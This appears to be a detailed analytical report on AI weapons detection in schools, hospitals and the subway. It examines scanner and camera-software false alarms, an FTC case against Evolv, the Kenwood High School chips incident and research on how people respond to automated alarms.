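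Hell Gate, a New York news site, used a similar request to obtain the results of a seven-month trial at Jacobi Medical Center, a city-run hospital in the Bronx. Of 194,000 people who walked through, just over 50,000 set off an alarm. About 43,800 of those alarms were false, and another 7,027 came from law enforcement officers, presumably carrying their service weapons. Even if the remaining 295 alarms were all for weapons, fewer than 0.6% of alarms found one on somebody other than an officer. Counting the officers' guns as correct detections would raise the precision to about 14%.

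Alarm logs usually don't include the weapons a system misses. If hospital staff had also counted the armed officers who walked through without setting off an alarm, they could have estimated the detection rate, at least for service pistols.

New York's police tested Evolv scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days in 2024 and published the results in a four-sentence statement. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports 2,749 scans, 118 false alarms, 12 knives and no guns, and the police put the false alarm rate at 4.29%. If each knife set off one alarm, about 9% of alarms were for knives, but the police would not say whether the knives were illegal or were tools that riders may carry. They also did not say how many officers the scanners required or how many riders refused a search.

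The Legal Aid Society called the trial "objectively a failure". The trial was too small to show whether the scanners can find guns. Police had seized 19 illegal guns in the transit system between January and 24 March that year, according to MTA (2024), the agency that runs the subway. If riders had carried a thousand times as many, that would be about 226 guns a day. Even at that rate, and assuming two million entries a day, a low figure for the subway, 2,749 scans would include only about 0.3 guns on average.

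| Site | Screened | Alarms | Weapons found | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore City high schools | 14,000 entries each morning | About 30% | None in one school year, one BB gun in the next | School system |
| Dorchester County schools | 145,460 scans | 33,515 (23%) | 123 | School system |
| Jacobi Medical Center | 194,000 people | Just over 50,000 (26%) | At most 295, leaving out officers | Hospital system |
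| New York subway | 2,749 scans | 118 false (4.3%), plus any for knives | 12 knives, no guns | Police |

Each organisation using the scanners did its own counting. The subway's much lower alarm rate could be because riders carried fewer laptops than students do, or because the police chose a lower sensitivity setting.

Researchers from S.T.O.P., a New York group that campaigns against surveillance, and IPVM, a firm that studies security equipment, watched Evolv scanners at three museums, a performing arts venue, a stadium and a bowling alley. S.T.O.P.'s *Stand By Me* reports that the scanners flagged a quarter of visitors, and up to 54% on rainy days, and that none of the visitors had a weapon. It also reports that operators ignored many alarms or made only a cursory check, so the observers could hardly have known what every visitor was carrying.

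Some districts have no counts because they ended their trials early. Pinellas County, Florida, ended a scanner trial at two high schools after 10 days because of long queues and false alarms, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Pinellas school leaders to give update on weapons detection system*, which does not name the vendor.

### Guns and knives that scanners found

Entry scanners have found real guns on students. Nashville police arrested a 17-year-old in March 2026 after a detector flagged a loaded handgun in his backpack (Blad, 2026, *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety*). WCNC Charlotte reported that Evolv scanners found a loaded gun at a high school in Charlotte, North Carolina, within their first month. Cera and Koppelman list three more cases from November 2024, in Illinois, Kentucky and Pittsburgh. In Pittsburgh, the scanner flagged the weapon but the school failed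 to confiscate it.

Evolv told WCNC Charlotte that its scanners had detected 170,000 concealed guns and knives in 2022. That total doesn't separate guns from knives or schools from other venues, and it comes without a count of alarms or misses. School records tend to show smaller numbers. In Rockford, Illinois, scanners at five high schools found five knives and repeatedly flagged laptops, according to data the district gave to a local television station.

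Several districts cite falling gun counts as evidence that their scanners work. Charlotte's schools recorded 31 guns on campus in 2021–22 and only three in the part of the following school year that WCNC Charlotte covered. The district had moved from random searches to scanning, which checks far more students, so working scanners should have found more guns unless students were bringing fewer. Deterrence is therefore plausible, but the district described 2021–22 as a year with an alarming increase in guns, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. Officers found one of the later guns only after breaking up a fight and searching the backpack of a student who had not gone through a scanner.

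In Prince William County, Virginia, scanners found no firearms in their first school year, and the number of other weapons found fell by 72%. Cera and Koppelman report that a school board member called this a good return on the investment. It may be, but a district could also cite a rise in weapons found as a success, and the number cannot be used to test the scanners if any change counts in their favour.

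### Utica and the case against Evolv

In 2022, the school district in Utica, New York, bought Evolv scanners for its 13 schools. On 31 October that year, a student at Proctor High School stabbed another student several times. BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* cites a source at the school who had seen footage of the attacker walking through the scanners on his way in. The knife was seven inches long according to the FTC, and more than nine according to BBC News.

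The superintendent, Brian Nolan, said the district's investigation had concluded that the system "was not designed to detect knives". The district replaced the scanners at Proctor with ten metal detectors but kept the scanners in its other 12 schools because it could not afford to replace them all. Staff at those schools later found three more knives, each time because someone reported it. The students who had them said they had walked through the scanners.

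The FTC cited the stabbing in its case against Evolv in November 2024. It said Evolv had advertised scanners that would detect all weapons, ignore harmless personal items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. The FTC alleged that the scanners instead missed weapons in schools and flagged laptops, binders and water bottles. Its examples include an off-duty police officer's gun that a scanner missed and a student's lunchbox that set one off, Gizmodo reported. When school officials raised the sensitivity after the stabbing, the false alarm rate doubled to 50%, which implies an earlier rate of about 25%, close to the rates in Dorchester County and at Jacobi.

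In 2023, Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting meant to detect more knives. The company warned that the setting would still miss some knives, would cause more false alarms and might require more staff. It also suggested conveyor belts so that staff could pass harmless items around the scanner. The FTC said this made the system more like an ordinary metal detector.

Evolv settled without paying a fine or admitting wrongdoing. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bars it from misrepresenting how well its scanners work and lets certain schools cancel their contracts. Blad reports that Evolv later said it had offered 65 districts the option to cancel and that five had accepted.

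Customer loyalty is weak evidence that Evolv's scanners work, although Cera and Koppelman present it as a sign that they do. Some of the security directors they interviewed were enthusiastic, and one said he had confiscated several guns on his first day with the system. But Utica kept scanners in 12 schools despite its superintendent's view of them, because replacing them would have cost too much. The offer also excluded schools that had bought 15 or more scanners or had first run a trial of at least 30 days, so it is a poor guide to the views of Evolv's customers as a whole.

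In a statement quoted in NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*, Evolv disagreed with the allegations and said the FTC had challenged old marketing material rather than the "core efficacy" of its products. The case did concern advertising, and because it ended in a settlement, no court decided how well the scanners work. But the advertising is hard to separate from the scanners' performance. According to Ferguson's summary of the complaint, the FTC alleged that they failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average sensitivity settings.

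### Gun detection on school cameras

The best-known miss by visual gun detection happened during the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville. Omnilert's software raised no alarm because the gun did not appear in front of a camera running the software. "This is not a case of the firearm not being recognized by the system," the company's chief executive, Dave Fraser, told NBC News.

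On that account, the problem was coverage rather than recognition, but it is unclear whether the school could have solved it with its existing cameras. A district spokesman blamed the cameras' placement, according to Gizmodo's *School’s AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting*. Omnilert's later statement to Undark referred only to cameras running the software and confirmed that there were cameras at the location. If a camera without the software had a view of the gun, the school could have fixed the problem by running the software on that camera too. Otherwise, it would have needed more cameras.

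In 2026, Antonyous Henin, whose arm was grazed by a bullet, sued Omnilert and the company that installed its system. The district had approved a $1 million contract for the system in 2023. According to Futurism, which reported on the suit soon after it was filed, Henin alleges that Omnilert knew, or should have known, that its software had limits that could cause it to miss a gun in an emergency. The suit quotes marketing that promised "unparalleled reliability" and detection "before a shot is fired". The software can detect a gun that early only if the attacker shows it to a camera before firing.

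Documented finds by camera software are harder to trace than those by entry scanners. In the security trade magazine article *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, Carder (2026) credits a detection system in one district with identifying six real firearms. The article's summary does not name the district, the vendor or anyone who confirmed the guns, so the claim rests on Carder's word. Six confirmed finds would be useful evidence that such software can detect guns in practice, but not of how reliably it does so.

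ZeroEyes told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 "fake and real guns". Most of them could be toys, which makes a large difference to a school. Counting both together makes some sense for the software, since a realistic replica may look exactly like a gun on camera. Seminole County, Florida, pays $250,000 for ZeroEyes, but county officials declined to say whether the system had ever stopped a real threat, Jacobs reports.

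Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University who co-wrote a 2024 paper on visual weapons detection, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world. His paper found little or no empirical evidence that such systems have prevented shootings in settings such as schools. Prevention is hard to prove because nobody can be sure what a student with a gun would have done. A vendor could more easily prove that its system detected guns, by providing a police report for each one.

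### Wi-Fi sensing in Pennsylvania

A newer kind of threat detector uses Wi-Fi signals to search for weapons under clothes or in bags. CurvePoint, a company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, installs small sensors near school entrances. People walking through and the objects they carry change how the radio waves bounce around the doorway. The software, called Wi-AI, alerts staff when it detects changes that it classifies as signs of a weapon.

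CurvePoint looked for 15 school districts to try its AI weapon detection system and found six, all in Pennsylvania, according to CBS News' *Hempfield Area School District delays rollout of AI weapon detection system*. Hempfield Area High School, near Pittsburgh, began installing it in December 2025 and planned to introduce it in late September 2026. By November, the district had put the launch on hold. TechSpot reports that the software had trouble distinguishing weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs.

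The district had hoped for 95% accuracy, but the superintendent, Mark Holtzman, told a local television station, "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much." Even 95% would have been a weak target, because a school where 2,000 students arrive each morning, almost all of them unarmed, would still have about 100 false alarms a day.

CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, replied that Hempfield was a place to test the technology "rather than an operational deployment". He blamed "environmental challenges that affect reliability and consistency", and said the company was not supporting operational deployments anywhere and had no date for starting. The district will get its money back and is keeping its existing walk-through detector, but it is open to testing the technology again.

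Smith's description of Hempfield as a test is fair, since the district never relied on the system. But it fits poorly with a press release from eight months earlier, in which CurvePoint (2026) announced a contract to cover four doors at another Pennsylvania high school and promised "real-time threat detection" without giving a detection rate or false alarm rate. The public record of the Hempfield trial does not include the number of entries, the number of alarms or any test with a known weapon. The trial therefore shows that false alarms were a serious problem, but not whether the system could find a gun.

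### One stadium test, two reports

The most detailed public evidence on Evolv's detection rate comes from a 2021 exercise at a football stadium in Columbus, Ohio. The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), at the University of Southern Mississippi, ran it during entry screening for a real match. Evaluators from the security field watched testers carry weapons through the scanners and rated the system out of three on each criterion. The real setting was a strength of the exercise, as Evolv says, because a laboratory would lack the crowd and the weather.

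NCS4 wrote a short public report and a longer private one, which IPVM obtained through a public records request. The public version gives Evolv an average score of 2.84 out of three. The private version gives it 1.3 for large knives, because the scanners missed 42% of them in 24 walk-throughs, according to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*. The scanners detected many types of guns every time, but missed one type of handgun on two passes.

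The detection rate for knives is uncertain because there were only 24 walk-throughs. If the walk-throughs were independent, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 39% and 76%. Even at 76%, the system would miss about a quarter of knives, although Evolv's chief executive had claimed that it had signatures for "all the large tactical knives".

The public report concealed this result by averaging it with others. According to IPVM, eight assessments of metal detection, including the one for knives, appeared as a single score of 2.7. In the overall average, that score had the same weight as the one for whether a tablet displayed a red icon when it lost its connection. The evaluators did not test laptops, umbrellas or large drink containers, so their results could not predict the false alarms that later troubled schools. An early draft warned that such objects "will" cause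 false alerts, but after an edit by an Evolv executive, the published version said that they "may" cause them.

Evolv advertised the exercise as validation by a "fully independent third party". According to Ferguson, the FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the exercise and had worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings. NCS4 told IPVM that Evolv's tracked changes were only feedback and that nobody had altered the ratings. It also said that its exercises lack the controls needed for validation and that its reports "are not research output". If so, Evolv should not have cited the exercise as validation, even if every score was correct. IPVM has long criticised Evolv, but neither Evolv nor NCS4 disputed the private report's results.

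The exercise is also old. Evolv told WCNC Charlotte that it had improved its technology since 2021, and newer results might be better.

### Results that remain private

Evolv lists several organisations that have tested Evolv Express since then: the Transportation Security Administration, a Department of Homeland Security laboratory (2025), the National Safe Skies Alliance (2024) and Metrix NDT (2024), which Evolv paid. The laboratory and the Alliance give their reports only to authorised organisations, and Evolv shares the Metrix report only with customers and prospective customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. A school district may therefore be able to read some of these results, but parents and outside researchers cannot. In 2024 Evolv backed away from a statement about tests by a UK government body, according to Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims*.

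Some customers run their own tests. The security director of the Madera school district in California told Cera and Koppelman that law enforcement officers had carried "every weapon imaginable" through the scanners and that the scanners worked, although lighter settings could miss some small knives. Schools in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, said their routine accuracy tests had exceeded expectations. Neither district gave the number of trials or misses, so another school cannot compare its results with theirs.

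Evolv defends its secrecy by arguing that a published list of its scanners' weaknesses would help attackers get past them. This is a reasonable concern for results on particular weapons, and BBC News also withheld some of those details. It is a much weaker reason to withhold false alarm rates, because knowing how often a laptop sets off the scanner would be of little use to someone with a gun. The FTC's order bans misrepresentations but leaves Evolv free to publish accurate figures.

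Evolv also points out that no universal standard for weapons detection exists. IPVM notes that the US National Institute of Justice has a standard for walk-through metal detectors that specifies test objects. Evolv could publish its results against such a standard, but a complete test would also need to include the laptops and water bottles that cause most of the alarms in schools.

Less is public about camera software, and Jacobs reports that few independent evaluations of ZeroEyes exist. No federal agency tracks which schools use AI weapons detection, according to Blad, so researchers have no national list of schools to ask for alarm records.

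## How reviewers, staff and police respond to alarms

The people who decide how to respond to an alarm can make two opposite mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence. A reviewer may confirm that a phone is a gun because the software has drawn a box around it. The cry-wolf effect is a slower or weaker response to alarms after many have been false. A guard who has checked 200 laptops that morning may only glance into the next bag and miss a gun under the books.

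Automation bias can also lead people to do nothing. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes over-reliance on automation as a known cause of bad outcomes in many kinds of computer-aided work, including cases where an operator fails to react.

### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish compliance, the tendency to act when an alarm system gives an alarm, from reliance, the tendency to take no action as long as it gives none. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* favours these terms because researchers can observe the behaviour without guessing its cause. A guard who ignores an alarm may distrust the scanner, or may be hurrying because of a long queue.

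Ideally, compliance would depend on how often alarms are right, and reliance on how often silence is right. When threats are rare, silence is nearly always right, even if the detector is poor. In the earlier example of a million entries and ten guns, a scanner that detects 95% of guns is wrong about once in 2 million times it stays silent. A scanner that detects only half of them is wrong about once in 200,000. No guard could notice the difference from experience. Guards therefore learn from daily work to distrust alarms and trust silence, whatever the detection rate.

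*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes the large number of false alarms in most safety work to designers setting thresholds low, a "fail-safe approach" that aims to miss as few critical events as possible. Operators who get repeated false alarms may trust the system less, react more slowly or stop responding. Operators who have high trust in a system rely on it more, which makes automation bias more likely.

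In a statement to WMAR-2 News (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*), Omnilert said its gun detection software sends anything that could be a firearm to trained reviewers, because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. This fail-safe policy makes sense only if the reviewers stay attentive through thousands of false alarms and everyone else accepts their decisions.

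### An experiment with false alarms and misses

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared the effects of false alarms and misses on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its permitted range in half of the 80 test trials, and the student had to press a button when it did.

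One group had no help with the gauge. The other three had an automated aid that gave a spoken alert when it detected a failure. One aid was perfect, one raised many false alarms and one missed most failures. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect. In the table, sensitivity measures how well students distinguished failures from normal readings (higher is better).

| Aid | Failures flagged | False alarms | Average response time | Sensitivity |
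|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 seconds | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0.42 seconds | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 1.91 seconds | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 0.88 seconds | 2.61 |

The aid with many false alarms flagged every failure, and 56% of its alarms were correct. Yet the students who used it were slower and less accurate than those with no aid. They eventually agreed with 93% of the correct alarms but took about four times as long to respond to them as students with the perfect aid did, probably because they checked the gauge first.

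The same students also accepted 35% of the false alarms. On trials with neither a failure nor an alarm, they wrongly reported a failure only 8% of the time, so the false alarms evidently influenced them. The group showed signs of both the cry-wolf effect and automation bias, even though everyone in it knew the aid raised false alarms.

Misses had a narrower effect. When the aid that missed most failures did raise an alarm, students responded as quickly as those with the perfect aid. They had also learned not to rely on it to flag every failure. They watched the gauge themselves and caught 95% of the failures it missed, but this took attention away from the joystick task.

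False alarms seemed to reduce reliance as well as compliance. Students whose aid gave many false alarms but never missed a failure did worse at the joystick task even before any alarm had sounded, as if they were still checking the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more readily than misses and come to regard the whole system as unreliable.

The groups had only about eight students each, and failures were far more common than guns are in schools. The comparison with unaided students is also less relevant to cameras, because those students were already watching the one gauge that mattered, while nobody watches all of Baltimore County's 9,500 school cameras. A camera system with many false alarms might still draw attention to a gun that nobody would otherwise have seen.

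### Airport screeners and other professionals

Airport screeners do a job similar to that of an alarm reviewer. Automated explosives detection marks X-ray images of bags that may contain explosives, and a screener then makes a decision. Airports are also testing automated detectors for guns and knives, according to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*.

Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger tested 122 airport screeners on a simulated X-ray task with explosives detectors of varying reliability (*Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, 2020). The screeners complied less with alarms when precision, the share of alarms that are correct, was lower. When the false alarm rate was 20% and precision was 30%, they ignored about half of the correct alarms on difficult targets.

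Screeners can cancel much of a good detector's benefit by dismissing correct alarms. Suppose a detector flags 90% of a difficult type of explosive, but screeners dismiss half of those alarms. They then act on alarms for only 45% of the explosives. A test of the detector alone would still show a 90% detection rate.

Precision was roughly 80 times lower for Dorchester County's school scanners than in that experiment. School guards wouldn't necessarily ignore more alarms than the airport screeners did, because they can open the bag and may have orders to do so every time. But S.T.O.P. observed scanner operators ignoring many alarms, which could be due to the cry-wolf effect, long queues or poor supervision.

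*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, covers 48 studies that examined alarms about hospital patients' vital signs. Of these, 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Staff sometimes ignored alarms, including ones that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and in some cases deliberately switched them off. The count gives small and large studies equal weight, so it does not measure the size of the effect.

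Some driving studies found that drivers complied less with warnings as false alarms increased, while others found about the same compliance at different false alarm rates. One of these studies found that drivers who ignored an unreliable system suffered less when it missed a hazard. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* reports a later experiment in which drivers ignored warnings whether the system was more or less reliable.

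### Searching for something that is almost never there

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even when no machine is helping them. In 2005, the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published an experiment that imitated baggage screening. Participants looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in 100 did. People gave up sooner when they expected to find nothing, although the tools were no harder to see.

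Part of the effect may come from pressing the wrong button out of habit. In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that the effect disappeared in a simpler search when participants could correct their previous answer. But Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported in 2009 that people still missed many rare targets in harder searches, even when they could correct themselves. Checking a bag or a blurred video frame is more like the harder searches.

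When an alarm goes off, a weapon may be present in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, so a person checking alarms spends most of the day finding nothing.

Experiments on breast cancer screening have studied how people search for rare targets with a computer's help. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants looked for masses in breast images, some of which the computer had marked. They missed far fewer masses that lay within the marked area, but they raised more false alarms when the computer marked the wrong place than when it marked nothing.

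In a related mistake, airport screeners miss more knives when an explosives detector has marked a different part of the same image. The mark may draw their attention away from the knife, or they may feel they have finished once they have dealt with the mark.

A written recommendation can have a similar effect. In *The message matters*, participants received a computer's recommendation on whether to recall a patient for further checks. Across four experiments, they missed more cancers when the recommendation was against a recall than when it was for one. Guards at an entry scanner may treat a green light in the same way, and may let a bag pass despite noticing something odd about it because the scanner did not flag it.

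None of these experiments tested people who check gun alarms from school cameras. Those reviewers are likely to make the same kinds of mistakes, but the size of each effect could differ considerably. They have to decide whether something already marked is a gun, which is easier than searching a full image, but the camera image is often worse than an X-ray.

### What a dispatcher tells police

Police may arrive at an alarm knowing only what they heard in a short radio message. Paul Taylor, a criminologist and former police officer, tested the effect of such messages in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*. In a firearms simulator, 306 officers responded to a report of a possible trespasser. On the way, some heard that the man appeared to be holding a gun, some heard that he was talking on a phone, and some heard nothing more.

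Of the officers who had heard about a gun, about 62% shot the man when he quickly produced a phone, compared with 28% of those who had received no update and 6% of those who had heard about a phone. The false report of a gun more than doubled the share of mistaken shootings, and the correct report of a phone prevented most of them.

The man's sudden movement made the scenario much more dangerous than meeting a student who puts his hands up. The percentages therefore do not predict how often police would shoot after a false alarm from a school. But Taylor assigned the messages at random, so the difference between the groups is good evidence that a report of a gun affects what officers do when they arrive.

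### Kenwood High School

At 7:04 p.m. on 20 October 2025, Omnilert's software raised an alarm on an image of Taki Allen, who was 16. He had just eaten a bag of chips and was waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School for a ride home from football practice. Maryland's inspector general for education later attributed the alarm to the position of his hand and found no bias in the software.

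Omnilert's monitoring team looked at the image before the alarm reached the school district. According to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, the team thought it closely resembled a gun and forwarded it within seconds. A company spokesman said that it still looked like a gun to most people, even those who knew it wasn't one. But Allen, who saw the picture when police showed it to him, said it "looked like a bag of chips."

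Three people then reviewed the alarm for the district and cancelled it by 7:06. According to Baltimore County Public Schools, they were its executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a police department official who works with schools. This second human check corrected the first one's error within about two minutes.

Fifteen people had received the alarm, five from the school system and ten from the police, according to The Baltimore Banner. Only the district's safety staff were responsible for deciding whether it was real. The school system says the others receive alarms and cancellations "for awareness purposes", but people who are told that a student may have a gun are likely to act on it.

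The principal opened the alarm from a text message on her phone, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on the student's hand could cause a user to miss the cancellation message. The principal told investigators that she noticed the message only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and spoken to police, who told her that officers had cleared the school grounds.

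At 7:17, eleven minutes after the cancellation, the principal reported the alarm to the police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, he called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". Police drew their guns, handcuffed Allen and searched him.

The report that reached the officers was more definite than the evidence, and they arrived expecting a gun, as in Taylor's experiment. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which relays an Ars Technica article, says that the principal's message had warned that the object "might not" be a weapon. If so, that warning was lost before the officers arrived.

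The principal looked at the video herself and tried to reach the people responsible, so her decision is not a simple example of automation bias. However, she did not have the result of their review. Her report then reached the police through the school's officer, separately from the system in which the reviewers had cancelled the alarm. The inspector general warned that the district loses control over alarm notifications once police become involved, which can create dangerous situations, WMAR-2 News reported.

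The district was unclear about the correct procedure. A spokesperson first said the principal had followed protocol by contacting the school's officer, then said administrators should work directly with central security staff. Investigators heard that principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but could not verify this because the district provided no attendance logs. According to UA.News, the report found that the Kenwood principal had received no Omnilert training.

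The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alarms, train executive staff and police twice a year, and have everyone use the Omnilert app instead of text messages. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had already retrained administrators and police partners in November 2025.

### What the students allege

On 17 November 2026, Allen and his three friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal, the district's safety director and police officers. They allege unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest, false imprisonment and negligence, among other claims. They want damages and a ban on the district's use of Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

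IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* gives the most detailed account of the complaint, which alleges that the software gave the alarm a confidence score of 90%. As with any detector score, this did not mean there was a 90% chance that Allen had a gun. The complaint also says that the district's reviewers recognised the object as a bag of chips, and that the principal later sent a screenshot of Allen to the school's officer, who forwarded it to police.

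The complaint says at least six police cars came to the school. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) reports that the complaint also describes eight officers running towards the boys, several with their guns drawn. The students say police forced all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. As the officers were leaving, one allegedly said, "Hey, thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem."

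The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, says the principal overrode the cancellation. That would be a more serious failure than not noticing it, which is what the inspector general's report describes. The complaint also alleges that the responding officers had the picture of Allen but did not look at it before drawing their guns. If so, sending police the image was not enough to correct the report of a weapon.

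Engel also says the county has 12 false alarms a day. He did not explain the figure, but it is plausible, since the software has sent staff thousands of alarms since 2023. The central reviewers would see every alarm, while a principal would receive only those from one school. Principals would therefore have much less practice judging the images and less reason to expect the next alarm to be false.

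Omnilert apologised to the students for what had happened and said it would respond to the complaint in court. The company told WMAR-2 News that the reviewers had cancelled the alarm, that everyone who received it had been notified, and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". But recipients can miss a notification, and the software could not stop someone from reporting the alarm by other means.

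### The clarinet alarm in Florida

At Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, ZeroEyes' software flagged a student carrying a clarinet, and the company's review of the alarm appears to have failed. Its analysts confirm alarms before notifying a school or police, yet the school went into a "code red" lockdown and police responded, as Jacobs reports. The principal told parents there had been no threat, but asked them to talk to their children about "the dangers of pretending to have a weapon".

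Her message suggests that the student was holding the clarinet like a gun, which could have misled a person as well as the software. The analysts may have shown automation bias, but they might have made the same mistake without an alarm. To tell which, researchers would have to show the image to other people who did not know the software had flagged it.

At both schools, the vendor's reviewers forwarded an alarm about a harmless object. In Baltimore County, district staff then reviewed the alarm and cancelled it. Jacobs does not describe a second review in the Florida district. Local staff may know that a school's band is practising when an analyst at a remote centre may not. But a second review takes time, and at Kenwood it did not prevent an armed response.

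Two incidents cannot show how often reviewers make mistakes. They became news because the reviews or the procedures that followed failed, whereas a correctly cancelled alarm rarely attracts attention. A vendor could provide much better evidence by publishing how many alarms its software raised, how many its reviewers passed on and how many of those involved real guns.

### The Kabul drone strike

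On 29 August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The decision to strike rested on the judgement of human analysts, not a machine-learning classifier. They had followed a car on live video and concluded that it carried explosives.

A suicide bomber had attacked Kabul's airport three days earlier, and US forces had intelligence that another attack was imminent and might involve a white Toyota Corolla. They followed one for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Analysts believed that the containers he and his colleagues loaded into the car held explosives. The New York Times later reported, based on security camera footage and interviews with his colleagues, that the containers held water.

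Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, led the official review. He found that errors in carrying out the strike, combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, had led to the deaths. Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. Because the team thought it was following an attacker, it read ordinary actions as preparations for an attack. He found no violation of law, but recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias, including assigning people to challenge the team's conclusions.

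Extra time reduced mistakes in Rivers's laboratory experiment with guns and tools, but in Kabul the team watched for hours and still could not see inside a closed container. A classifier that flagged the containers would have had the same limit, and its alarm might have made the team more confident.

### Safeguards with evidence behind them

Reviewers may make fewer mistakes if they form their own opinion before seeing the computer's results. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants who used the computer to confirm a decision missed 21% of cancers, while those who used it interactively during the search missed 32%. The first group raised no more false alarms than the second. But the two groups took part in separate experiments, so other differences might explain some of the gap.

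A school could try something similar by first showing reviewers the video without a box or score, then revealing what the software had marked. Reviewers would still know there had been an alarm, unless the system also showed them some ordinary clips. Nobody appears to have published a test of this for gun alarms. The extra step would add a few seconds to each review.

Experiments with Dixon's students and with the airport screeners support raising precision as another safeguard. Any change that removes false alarms without losing real ones should improve the human response too. Where precision is below 50%, Hügli and colleagues recommend giving operators clear instructions on how to respond to alarms. For example, a rule might require a guard to open the flagged compartment every time. They based this recommendation on how screeners behaved, but it still needs to be tested directly.

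Practice with known threats can help people who search for rare ones. In experiments that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007, short periods of frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again. Airports already insert pictures of fictional threats into X-ray images of real bags. A company that checks gun alarms could add staged images to its reviewers' queue, as long as none of them reached a school or the police. The company could also use the results to measure each reviewer's detection rate, which it can't do with real alarms because they are too rare.

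Taylor's experiment supports giving officers accurate information before they arrive. A dispatcher could tell them that software raised the alarm, what reviewers concluded and whether anyone at the school saw a gun. But Taylor did not test whether officers respond well when a dispatcher expresses doubt.

The evidence for the changes at Kenwood is weaker. Sending alarms to fewer people and keeping the cancellation visible would address specific failures that investigators found, but nobody has measured how many armed responses such changes prevent. Training twice a year may help staff remember the procedure, but a principal could still miss a cancellation. A more reliable arrangement might require the police dispatcher to ask the district's reviewers whether an alarm is still active before sending officers, unless someone reports seeing a gun. The district could test this with drills that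 include a cancelled alarm and count how often anyone still calls for police.

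## What a false alarm costs and where to set the threshold

In the earlier example of a million entries and ten guns, about 1 alarm in 1,050 is real. A school with such a scanner may still be right to check every flagged bag, depending on how much harm a detected gun would have done and how burdensome each check is.

### When an alarm justifies acting

Let p be the probability that a flagged person is a real threat, C_F the cost of acting on a harmless person, and C_M the harm prevented by acting on a real threat. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_F and an expected benefit of p × C_M. It is worthwhile when the benefit is larger:

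p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_F

Solving for p gives the cutoff:

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If C_M is 99 times C_F, for example, acting is justified whenever p is above 1%.

Each possible response to an alarm has its own cutoff. Suppose a bag check costs $1 in staff and student time and always finds the gun, and that one in 1,000 guns carried into the buildings would kill one person. *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, cites a study for the Department of Homeland Security that values a saved life at about $7 million. Finding a gun therefore prevents $7,000 of harm on average, and the cutoff is 1 / 7,001, or 0.014%. An alarm from this scanner has a 0.095% chance of being real, so the check is worthwhile. The school spends about $1,050 on checks for each $7,000 of harm it prevents.

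Police might instead respond to the same alarm with drawn guns. This example assumes that the fear, the handcuffs and the police time cost $2,000 per response, and that officers kill a harmless person in one of every 10,000 such encounters, which adds an average of $700. It also assumes, generously, that armed officers prevent twice as much harm as a bag check. The cutoff is then 2,700 / 16,700, or 16%, about 170 times the chance that the alarm is real. The 1,050 armed responses would cost about $2.8 million and prevent $14,000 of harm.

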